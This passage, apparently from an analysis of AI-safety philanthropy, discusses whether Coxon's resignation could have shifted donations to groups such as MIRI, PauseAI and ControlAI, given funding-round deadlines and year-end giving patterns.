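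Institutional funders would have been slow to respond in any case. SFF had closed its 2026 rounds to applicants by July. Oliver Habryka announced a new fund, Lightcone Commons, in 2026 with initial money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others. It expects to give away about $20 million this year, but its first round closed on 23 August, so a group that wanted to expand because of Coxon's resignation was too late to apply. Evaluators could still have become more favourable to campaigns that had applied earlier. Many AI company employees who sympathised with Coxon also held most of their wealth in shares they could not yet freely sell.

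December will be a better test, because American donors give heavily at the end of the tax year. MIRI received 71% of its 2025 donations from Christmas Day onwards. But it had a matching pledge and an urgent target that year, and it now has about two years of reserves, so donations to MIRI could fall in December 2026 even if support for a halt has grown. A rise at PauseAI or ControlAI might be due as much to Sanders's bill or Amodei's appeal as to Coxon.
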